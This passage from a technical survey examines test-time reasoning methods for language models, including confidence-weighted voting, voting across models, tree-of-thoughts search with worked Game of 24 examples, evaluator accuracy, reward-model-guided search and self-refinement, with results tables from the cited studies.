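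A similar rule based on entropy failed for a different reason. Bahuguna averaged the uncertainty over every token in a response, but only one of the about 600 tokens in a typical response was the answer. The average was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so the answer barely affected the rule, which was measuring how predictable the wording was.

Bahuguna also compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely option at the answer token alone, but this did not solve the problem. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds typically favored the chosen letter by more than 700 million to one. The preceding reasoning had apparently already determined the choice, much as in the committed failures that Thoria and colleagues looked for in token probabilities.

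A confidence score can separate easy questions from hard ones, or it can show which of several conflicting answers to the same question is right. A vote needs the second kind of information. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had odds above about 22,000 to one, so the score carried a little information. When Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference disappeared.

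Regenerating part of a chain of thought may help show whether its answer is correct. Bahuguna describes an experiment by Iwase and others (2026), who truncated chains from reasoning models and regenerated the rest. Chains with correct answers reproduced their own answer more often than chains with wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The method resembles a truncation probe and requires generating extra text for every chain checked.

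### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using signals such as token probabilities, response length and hedging words, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the 1,010 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. For three chains to outvote five, their average weight must be more than 5/3 that of the five. Few confidence scores differ that much between chains for the same question.

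Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report large gains from a method that looks similar. They score each token by the k most likely candidates at its position:

confidence = −(1/k) Σ log P(candidate)

The score is high when one candidate has almost all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. One version of the method, tail confidence, averages the score over the last 2,048 tokens of a chain. The researchers drew 512 chains per problem and weighted the votes by confidence, with and without first discarding the chains with the lowest confidence. The table shows some of the results on mathematics competitions. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

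| Model and competition | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

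The two studies agree that weighting the full set of chains has little effect on accuracy. Across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark that Fu and colleagues tabulate, it changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Their gains came from discarding 90% of the chains, which raised accuracy in 11 combinations, though by only 0.1 points in two of them, and lowered it in three. Althoubi did not test this filtering, which would leave only one chain out of eight.

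A vote among only the most confident chains can pick the right answer even when a confidence-weighted vote does not. Suppose that 40 of 100 chains reach the right answer and 60 reach the same wrong one. Suppose also that confidence scores average 16 for the right chains and 15 for the wrong ones, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The averages are too close for weighting to overturn the majority, so the wrong answer still wins by about 900 to 640. But because the averages differ by a full standard deviation, about eight of the ten most confident chains are right, and a vote among those ten picks the right answer.

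The same arithmetic can turn a correct vote into an error. If 60 chains are right but the 40 wrong ones are more confident by the same margin, about eight of the ten most confident chains are wrong. Filtering therefore helps only on questions where the model tends to be more confident in its right chains than in its wrong ones. Fu and colleagues list high confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation, and it may explain the four-point loss for gpt-oss-120b on HMMT.

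Whether a signal counts for or against an answer can also depend on whether the model runs with thinking on or off. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability at the answer token counted for the answer with thinking off and against it with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B, it counted against the answer in both conditions.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, but every run drew from the same pool of chains and the same few problems. HMMT has 30 problems, so the largest gain in the table corresponds to about four of them.

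Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested similar filters with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 128 chains per question. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a plain vote scored 81.7%. Keeping only the most confident 10% of chains reduced this to 73.3% or 74.7%, depending on how they measured confidence. Keeping 90% changed the score by no more than 0.3 points. The 10% filter also reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, by at most one or two points.

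Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to the smaller number of chains, since 10% of 128 leaves only about 13 votes, compared with about 51 in the earlier study. That probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because a random set of 13 votes usually does nearly as well as a much larger one. A loss of seven or eight points suggests that the confident chains were often the wrong ones. The researchers also trained a small network that uses a chain's full sequence of confidence scores to predict whether the chain is correct. Weighting the votes by these predictions improved on the plain vote by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

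Confidence is more dependable for reducing the amount of generated text than for improving accuracy. Fu and colleagues also built a version that stops a chain as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete chains for the same problem. It also stops sampling once the answers largely agree. Its stricter form used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote among 512 chains, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. A developer who wants to use a filter for accuracy should first test it on questions with known answers, with the model and number of chains they plan to use.

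### Pooling different models

A majority vote across different models can be less accurate than the best single model, even though one model might avoid a mistake that another keeps repeating. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also did better than the vote.

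Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas two models guessing among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On some questions, the models had a common reason to fail, such as a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent for their training data.

The 15 models scored 74.6% on average, and the vote beat that by almost ten points. The vote lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%. A vote among the four strongest models would be a fairer test of whether shared errors alone make pooling useless.

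At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers. It is also a poor guide to how much a better way of choosing among the models' answers could gain.

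Models trained separately by different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). About 38% would be expected to match by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be due to chance. The answer key may also be wrong for some of these questions, which would make two correct models look as if they shared an error.

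The pattern also appears in stronger models on questions they mostly get right. Bahuguna summarizes a study by Zhang and others (2026), separate from the work on commitment above, that tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Both models answered about 90% correctly, but they were consistently wrong on the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Some overlap is inevitable, since a question hard for one model is often hard for another.

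Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The results are compatible because Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included those that the second model got right. Their questions also had free-text answers, without a list of tempting wrong options, and their second model was much larger.

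A second model can therefore be more useful for checking an answer than for adding one vote. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the hidden states of both. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate test of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02 with a second model of 3 billion parameters, but 0.04 to 0.05 with models of 70 billion or more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's hidden states, so a large part of the benefit may come from having a stronger model read the answer.

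## Searching a tree of partial solutions

Tree of thoughts intervenes while the model is still working on a solution, whereas votes and second-model checks work on finished answers. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls this control over commitment at intermediate stages the method's main advantage. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Tree of Thoughts*, drawing on research from the 1950s that treated problem solving as a search through a tree of possible moves.

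To set up a search, a developer makes four choices:

1. What counts as a step. It should be small enough for the model to propose several good versions and large enough for an evaluator to judge. It may be an equation, a word in a crossword or a plan for an essay.
2. How the model proposes steps. It can write the next step several times independently, which suits long steps such as paragraphs. It can also list several options in one response, which avoids duplicates when the steps are short.
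3. How the evaluator scores the results. It can rate each partial solution separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare them and vote for the most promising one.
4. In what order the search proceeds. Breadth-first search extends all the partial solutions it has kept, scores the results and keeps the best b of them. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or the score falls below a threshold. It then backtracks to the previous step and tries the next candidate.

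Branching helps only if the branches differ. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, warns that options listed in a single response tend to cluster around a few likely ideas. Independent samples can be repetitive too. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had a model branch into eight pieces of creative writing per prompt. At temperature 1, an average of only 2.8 of the eight were distinct, by an automatic measure. When their system started each branch with its own guidance, such as a personality or an audience to write for, the average rose to 4.9.

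### One game, step by step

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Yao and colleagues use 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. One solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

Suppose instead that a single chain of thought opens with 4 + 9 = 13. This leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. Unless the chain goes back, it will fail even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct. There are 30 possible first moves, counting sums, products, positive differences and quotients in either order, and only four of them can still lead to 24.

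A tree search has the model propose several first moves before it develops any of them. The candidates might look like this:

| First move | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 13 = 52 | 9, 10, 52 | No |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes, 4 × (19 − 13) |

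The evaluator has to estimate the last column. Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to try a few combinations of the remaining numbers, consider whether the numbers were far too large or too small, and label them "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". They repeated this three times for each candidate.

A few tries may be enough to solve 4, 4 and 10. Ruling out 10, 13 and 13 is harder, because the numbers are a plausible size and 10 + 13 is only one short of 24. But a wrong "maybe" does no harm if the search also keeps a branch that works. The search then extends each kept branch, scores the new results and repeats this for the third equation.

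### The original results

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 games that people find relatively hard.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to ten revisions, using feedback on whether it was correct | 27% |
| At least one of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
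| Tree of thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, as in the example above. Tree of thoughts solved 45% of the games while keeping only one partial solution per step, so much of its gain came from comparing candidates before choosing. Keeping five raised the success rate to 74%.

The 4% for a single chain is a weak baseline. A simple program can check a finished equation, so a developer could sample 100 chains and return any correct answer. This approach solved 49% of the games, using about 6,700 generated tokens and costing $0.47 per game, compared with 5,500 tokens and $0.74 for tree of thoughts. Tree of thoughts was still much better, but its lead over this baseline was 25 percentage points, compared with 70 over a single chain.

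The researchers also tried depth-first search on 20 small crosswords, with up to 100 steps per puzzle, each filling in one word. If GPT-4 judged that any remaining clue had become impossible, the search pruned that branch (stopped exploring it) and backtracked.

| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
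| Tree of thoughts without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree of thoughts without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Pruning and backtracking improved the overall results, but pruning also removed some correct solutions. GPT-4 sometimes rejected rare words it did not recognize, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search reached solutions to four puzzles, three of which the standard version had missed. It submitted only one of the four, because its rule for choosing a final answer picked a different state for the other three.

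The benefit was smaller on tasks that needed less search. On 100 grade-school math problems, GPT-4 scored 90% with tree of thoughts and 86% with chain of thought. In a creative writing task, GPT-4 rated passages from tree of thoughts at 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought. Passages written directly and then revised repeatedly scored 7.67, so matching tree of thoughts on this task did not require a search.

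### Other search orders

Beam search is a breadth-first search that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and permanently discards the rest. Yao and colleagues used this kind of search for the Game of 24. Best-first search keeps every partial solution it has not yet extended and always continues with the one that has the highest score, wherever it is in the tree.

Monte Carlo tree search decides where to look next partly by how often it has already looked there. It repeats four stages:

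1. It moves down the tree from the question, choosing a branch at each fork.
2. At the end of the path, it has the model propose one or more new steps.
3. It scores the result, often after letting the model complete the solution.
4. It updates the average score and the number of visits of every branch along the path.

A common rule for the first stage is to choose the branch with the highest value of

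v + c √(log n_parent / (n + 1))

Here v is the branch's average score, n and n_parent are the number of times the search has visited the branch and the fork, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favors less explored branches. If c = 1 and the search has visited a fork 20 times, a branch with an average of 0.7 after 15 visits gets 1.13, while one with an average of 0.5 after four visits gets 1.27. The search therefore tries the second branch next despite its lower average, which lets it move away from an early favorite.

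Sharon recommends best-first search for shallow tasks with predictable steps, and depth-first or Monte Carlo search for deep problems, where the value of a step may become clear only much later. However, exploring a deep tree takes a lot of computation. Three options at each of ten steps produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete paths.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Suppose only one branch leads to the right answer and the evaluator keeps it with probability p at each step. If the errors are independent and the search never returns to a branch it has dropped, the right branch survives d steps with probability p^d.

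| Chance of keeping the right branch at each step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

An evaluator good enough for the three equations in a Game of 24 may therefore be useless for a long proof. Real searches can do better than this, because several branches may lead to the answer and some methods can return to a branch they passed over. They can also do worse, because the model has to propose a good step before the evaluator can keep it.

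Re-ranking, also called best-of-N, avoids this repeated risk. The model writes N complete solutions, and the evaluator scores each one and selects the best. Chen, White and colleagues (2024) compared re-ranking with tree search in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, using CodeLlama-13B to write database queries and small programs for math problems.

To control the evaluator's accuracy, the researchers simulated one that knew the correct results. It returned the true score with a set probability and the reverse score otherwise. At settings of 80% or below, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking. At 90%, it improved sharply and did better than re-ranking. In this setup, tree search therefore starts to outperform re-ranking somewhere between 80% and 90% accuracy, although the researchers recommend at least 90%.

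Tree search is so sensitive to scoring errors partly because it risks them each time it scores a new set of candidates, whereas re-ranking does so only once. With scoring accuracy set to 80%, a wrong program has a 20% chance of looking right. Among five wrong programs, the chance that at least one looks right is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

Most of the real evaluators tested fell short of this level. When shown one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct one a higher score 76% of the time on both sets of database questions and 94% of the time on the math problems. CodeLlama-13B did so between 49% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the evaluators the results of running the programs raised their accuracy by up to 30 points on the database questions. Even then, tree search gained almost nothing over re-ranking and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

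A perfect evaluator does not guarantee a successful search either. On the harder set of database questions, tree search with a perfect evaluator solved 29.3%, while a method that repeatedly revised complete queries solved 32.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The tree search scored each partial query by having the model complete it. Until one of the completions was correct, every branch could score zero, leaving no basis for choosing among them.

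Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, attributing success mainly to the generator, the model that proposes the steps. They replaced either the generator or the evaluator with a simulated one of known accuracy and varied the size of the model in the other role. On the Game of 24, larger generators did much better, while Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did about equally well as evaluators.

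The two studies are compatible. In the second, more accurate simulated evaluators improved results with every generator, but the size of the evaluating model made little difference because larger models were hardly better at judging steps. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to fix a poor evaluator by using a larger model of the same kind.

The results also show why proposals matter. In the first two steps of the Game of 24, fewer than a quarter of the generated steps were distinct moves that could still lead to 24. No evaluator can select a good step that is missing from the list. Yao and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they combined GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5:

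| Model proposing steps | Model evaluating them | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested tree of thoughts on puzzles in which the solver must work out which of three characters always lie and which always tell the truth. It often did worse than ordinary chain of thought, and did better only with a highly accurate simulated evaluator. The researchers suggest that the puzzles offer too few choices for search to help much. There are only eight possible solutions, compared with 1,536 ways to arrange the numbers and operations in a Game of 24.

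### Searching with trained reward models

A process reward model is trained to score the individual steps of a solution, so it should guide a search better than a general model with a prompt. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* on 23 sets of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter math model from Alibaba and the reward model made for it.

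Choosing the best of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo search 71.2%. Neither difference was significant, and both methods generated considerably more text. Best-first search scored only 46.0%. At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so the reward model sometimes ranked a wrong solution above a correct one even when scoring complete solutions.

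Cinquin and colleagues attribute the search results to unreliable scores for early steps. The correlation between the reward model's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of this decline is unavoidable. Even a perfect judge of early steps could not predict every outcome, because a model can make a mistake after a good early step.

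Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 candidates at each step, instead of 6, did not improve accuracy, which went from 71.6% to 71.2%. This is a better sign that the scores were at fault, because with reliable scores the larger choice should have led to better steps.

A guided search can also fall behind plain sampling as the number of samples grows. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, with a single sample, guided search performed over 20% better in one comparison. With more samples, it improved more slowly than plain sampling and eventually did worse, especially on hard problems. A guided search may discard the same kind of correct step every time, while plain sampling keeps producing new attempts.

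### Deleting the right branch

Pruning saves computation but commits the search to the evaluator's judgment. Averaging several scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent preference for the wrong branch. In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how large this bias can be on the task of finding the shortest round trip through 50 points.

They averaged 16 scores for each candidate and looked at what they call conflict cases. In these cases, the best next step ranked fifth on average, so a search that kept the top four candidates discarded it 64.4% of the time. Keeping six reduced this to 39.1%. As the name suggests, these cases are probably harder than usual, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such errors occur overall.

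A Game of 24 with 4, 7, 8 and 8 shows how such a mistake can happen. Qian and colleagues suppose that the evaluator gives these average scores:

| First move | Numbers left | Score | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes, 4 × (7 − 1) |

A search that keeps only the two candidates with the highest average ratings discards the only one that works. Collecting more ratings will not change this if the averages stay the same.

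The researchers derive how far apart two branches must be for deletion to be safe. Suppose an evaluator's average score can be off by up to L in either direction, however many ratings it gives. If one branch scores below another by 2L or less, their true order may be the reverse, so a safe rule deletes only branches that score more than 2L below the leader. Because the scores can also understate a branch's true disadvantage by up to 2L, the rule is certain to delete a branch only if its true disadvantage exceeds 4L. On a scale of 100 with L = 5, that is 20 points.

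L is unknown in practice, so Qian and colleagues ran existing search methods on separate tasks, checked afterwards which branches could have led to a solution, and measured how far those branches had trailed the leading one. They used these gaps to set a threshold, and on new tasks they deleted only branches that trailed by more than the threshold.

They tested the rule with five search methods on three kinds of tasks, allowing 100 to 500 model or tool requests per task. On average, it reduced the work at every budget. It also improved the quality of the results, but the gain was clear only at the two smallest budgets. With the rule, a method called ToolTree scored 4.4 points higher and, in runs that ended without hitting a limit, used about 24% fewer tokens. The accompanying guarantee covers only the paths that the original search would have taken, and deleting branches can send the search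 down different ones.

A search can also use scores without discarding every low-scoring branch. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) lets the evaluator influence which steps the model takes, but leaves some of the choice to chance. The method generates several independent solutions this way, then takes a vote. This keeps more variety than always continuing the top-scoring branches, and can steer the model toward solutions that plain sampling would rarely produce.

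### When a larger budget doesn't help

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) examined whether searching longer can make up for a weak evaluator. They gave two search methods between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem. One was a form of Monte Carlo search. The other merged branches that scored as similar on an automatic measure and permanently discarded the merged branch's unexplored steps. The table shows how often each method produced any finished answer, right or wrong, on 500 math problems with Llama 3.1 8B.

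| Method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Merging similar branches | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

With the smallest budget, Monte Carlo search produced no answer for 74% of the problems. It uses its first tokens to explore, when its scores are not yet reliable enough to guide it. Merging reached an answer sooner, but it used about 2,000 tokens on average whatever the budget. Mahila and colleagues conclude that merging cannot benefit from a larger budget. That is too strong for these problems, because the share for which merging produced an answer rose by almost 15 points as the budget grew.

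On grade-school problems with a smaller Llama model, merging produced an answer for only about 42% of the problems at every budget. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, the search ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems. The researchers think the similarity measure treated different ideas from the smaller model as the same, so the search discarded too many of them.

More searching can reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested a Monte Carlo search modeled on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. They trained Llama 2 7B on each task, along with a second network to score partial solutions. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000.

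In the failed cases, the search itself committed prematurely, concentrating on a few first steps and hardly exploring the others. It tended to choose the step with the most visits, so a step favored early could win simply because the search kept returning to it.

The revised search tries every candidate first step before dropping any. With eight candidates and a budget of 24 search runs, each candidate gets one run, the best four get two more each, and the best two get another four each. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose with the budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% to 58.4%. On the Game of 24, it reached 85.3% at the largest budget, compared with 82.9% for the original search and 54.1% for choosing the best of 32 complete solutions. The model is old and its scores are low, but both searches used the same model and scoring network, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the search divides its budget.

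### Limiting the width of the tree

The strongest recent evidence for search comes from *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method resembles Monte Carlo search but limits how many partial solutions it holds at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can only extend partial solutions at that depth or deeper. It therefore uses its budget to finish solutions rather than generate more alternatives to the first few steps. With a limit of W per depth and a maximum depth of D, the basic version generates at most W × D partial solutions, plus the finished ones.

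The table shows average accuracy and the number of tokens generated per problem, in thousands. The Llama results cover math and programming, and the Qwen3 results also include logic puzzles.

| Model | Best-of-N | Beam search | Monte Carlo search | Width-limited search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% (15k) | 56.9% (10k) | 56.1% (65k) | 62.4% (21k) |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7% (39k) | 34.4% (49k) | 35.0% (111k) | 38.4% (33k) |
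| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% (36k) | 40.7% (48k) | 41.2% (115k) | 45.7% (30k) |

The new method had the highest average for all three models, and every kind of tree search did better than best-of-N. This contrasts with what Cinquin and colleagues found using a different model, one specialized for math. The token counts include only the text of the solutions, not the work the evaluator does to read each partial solution, so the savings over best-of-N for the Qwen3 models may be smaller than they look or may disappear.

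The width limit also restricts backtracking. If the search has filled the fifth step, it can no longer try a new first step, even if all its current branches share the same early mistake. An optional feature reduces this problem by making room for different openings. When the search finishes a solution, it deletes the other branches that began the same way.

### Search with reasoning models

A reasoning model already tries alternatives and returns to earlier ideas within a single chain, so an outside search may have less to add. The Qwen3 results above probably come from models with thinking switched off, because Qwen3-8B solved only 22.4% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. Width-limited search raised this to 42.7%. Judging by Althoubi's experiments, switching on thinking helps the same model more than search does on AIME questions.

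*HyPER* (2026) directly compares several methods on a small test set, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using a Qwen3 thinking model with 30 billion parameters and comparable amounts of computation for each method.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Vote among complete chains | 25 |
| Reward-guided tree search, 8 branches | 24 |
| Reward-guided tree search, 16 branches | 25 |
| A second reward-guided tree search | 22 |
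| Monte Carlo tree search | 22 |

The researchers suggest that reasoning models learn to write long, coherent chains, and that splitting these chains into separately scored steps disrupts them. This is plausible because a reasoning model may write down a wrong idea and reject it a few lines later, and an evaluator could drop the branch before then. But the largest difference is only three problems, and the researchers themselves adapted the search methods to support their choice of a method based on complete chains. The test shows no benefit from search, but it is too small to establish that search does harm.

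### Tasks with checkable steps

In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the field and conclude that search works best when a reliable check is available, such as a numerical answer or a set of tests for a program. They report typical gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in such areas, though sampling several solutions and applying the same check would also produce some of that gain. Search has a clearer advantage when a program can also check partial solutions, because it can then abandon bad branches early.

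*LogicTrack* (2026) does this for logical reasoning. A formal logic solver checks each step, and the search continues from the part of the chain that has passed. If the model has written several steps at once, the solver can check them in turn without another call to the model. In the Monte Carlo version, a branch ends as soon as a step gets a score of zero.

Puzzles with simple, well-defined states also allow safer ways to save work. A search can skip any state that contains nothing earlier states didn't, however an evaluator rates it. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that such a rule could remove an average of 88.2% of the states in the Game of 24. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports that a different search solved 81% of games using 15,300 tokens per game, fewer than tree of thoughts used in the same test.

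The Game of 24 is unusually well suited to search because it takes only three steps, and a short program could determine whether any partial solution can still reach 24 by trying all the remaining combinations. The same program would solve the game without a language model. In more realistic tasks, a program can often check whether a step is valid but not whether it can lead to a solution. In the Game of 24, the opening step 4 + 9 = 13 would pass a validity check because it is correct arithmetic and follows the rules, even though it makes the game impossible to win.

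## Having the model critique and revise its own answer

Critique and revision start from a finished draft, whereas a tree search scores partial solutions. A developer can add critique and revision with only a few extra prompts and no separate evaluator.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described a loop that many later studies use for comparison:

1. The model answers the question.
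2. The same model receives the question and its answer, with a prompt asking for feedback.
3. The loop ends if it has reached a set number of rounds or if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer, with all its earlier answers and feedback in the input, and the loop returns to step 2.

The researchers allowed up to four rounds. Their prompts included examples of useful feedback, which points to a specific passage and proposes a change. In one case, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model's feedback was that this was slow and the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and the revised program used it.

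The table shows some of GPT-4's results. On the three tasks scored by preference, each figure is the share of side-by-side comparisons that a version won.

| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that must include 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Dialogue replies | Preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
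| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Grade-school math | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Revision helped where the model could easily see what was missing, or where many different answers were acceptable. It did almost nothing in math, which the researchers attribute to the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have missed at least three quarters of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in math rose to more than 5 points.

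### Repairs and damage

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones, but it can also do the reverse. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and d the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad

Whether revision helps or hurts can depend on the model's initial accuracy. Suppose that a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 6% of its right ones. If it starts at 80% accuracy, it gains 4 points (0.2 × 0.2) and loses 4.8 (0.8 × 0.06), for a net loss of 0.8 points. If it starts at 40%, it gains 12 points and loses 2.4, for a net gain of 9.6.

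Setting the change to zero gives the highest damage rate at which the loop still breaks even:

d* = r(1 − a)/a

| Accuracy of first answers | Break-even damage rate if revision repairs 20% of errors |
|---|---|
| 40% | 30.0% |
| 60% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 1.1% |

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more cautious it has to be about revising them, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time and revision fixes one in five of its wrong answers, spoiling one in 95 of its right answers cancels the gain.

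If both rates stayed constant over repeated rounds, accuracy would move toward r/(r + d), wherever it started. With the rates above, that is 76.9%. A model that began at 40% would reach 49.6% after one round and 56.7% after two, while one that began at 80% would slowly decline. Real rates will change, because the errors that survive the first round are probably harder to repair.

### The dispute over reasoning

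Early papers reported that self-correction improved reasoning as well. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these papers had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The loop ended as soon as an answer was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one, and d in the formula was zero by design.

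The researchers repeated the experiments with up to two rounds of revision, first with the answer key and then without it.

| Model and questions | First answer | Stopping when the key shows a right answer | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CSQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CSQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

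On multiple-choice questions, much of the gain with the answer key could come from guessing. CSQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed again among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

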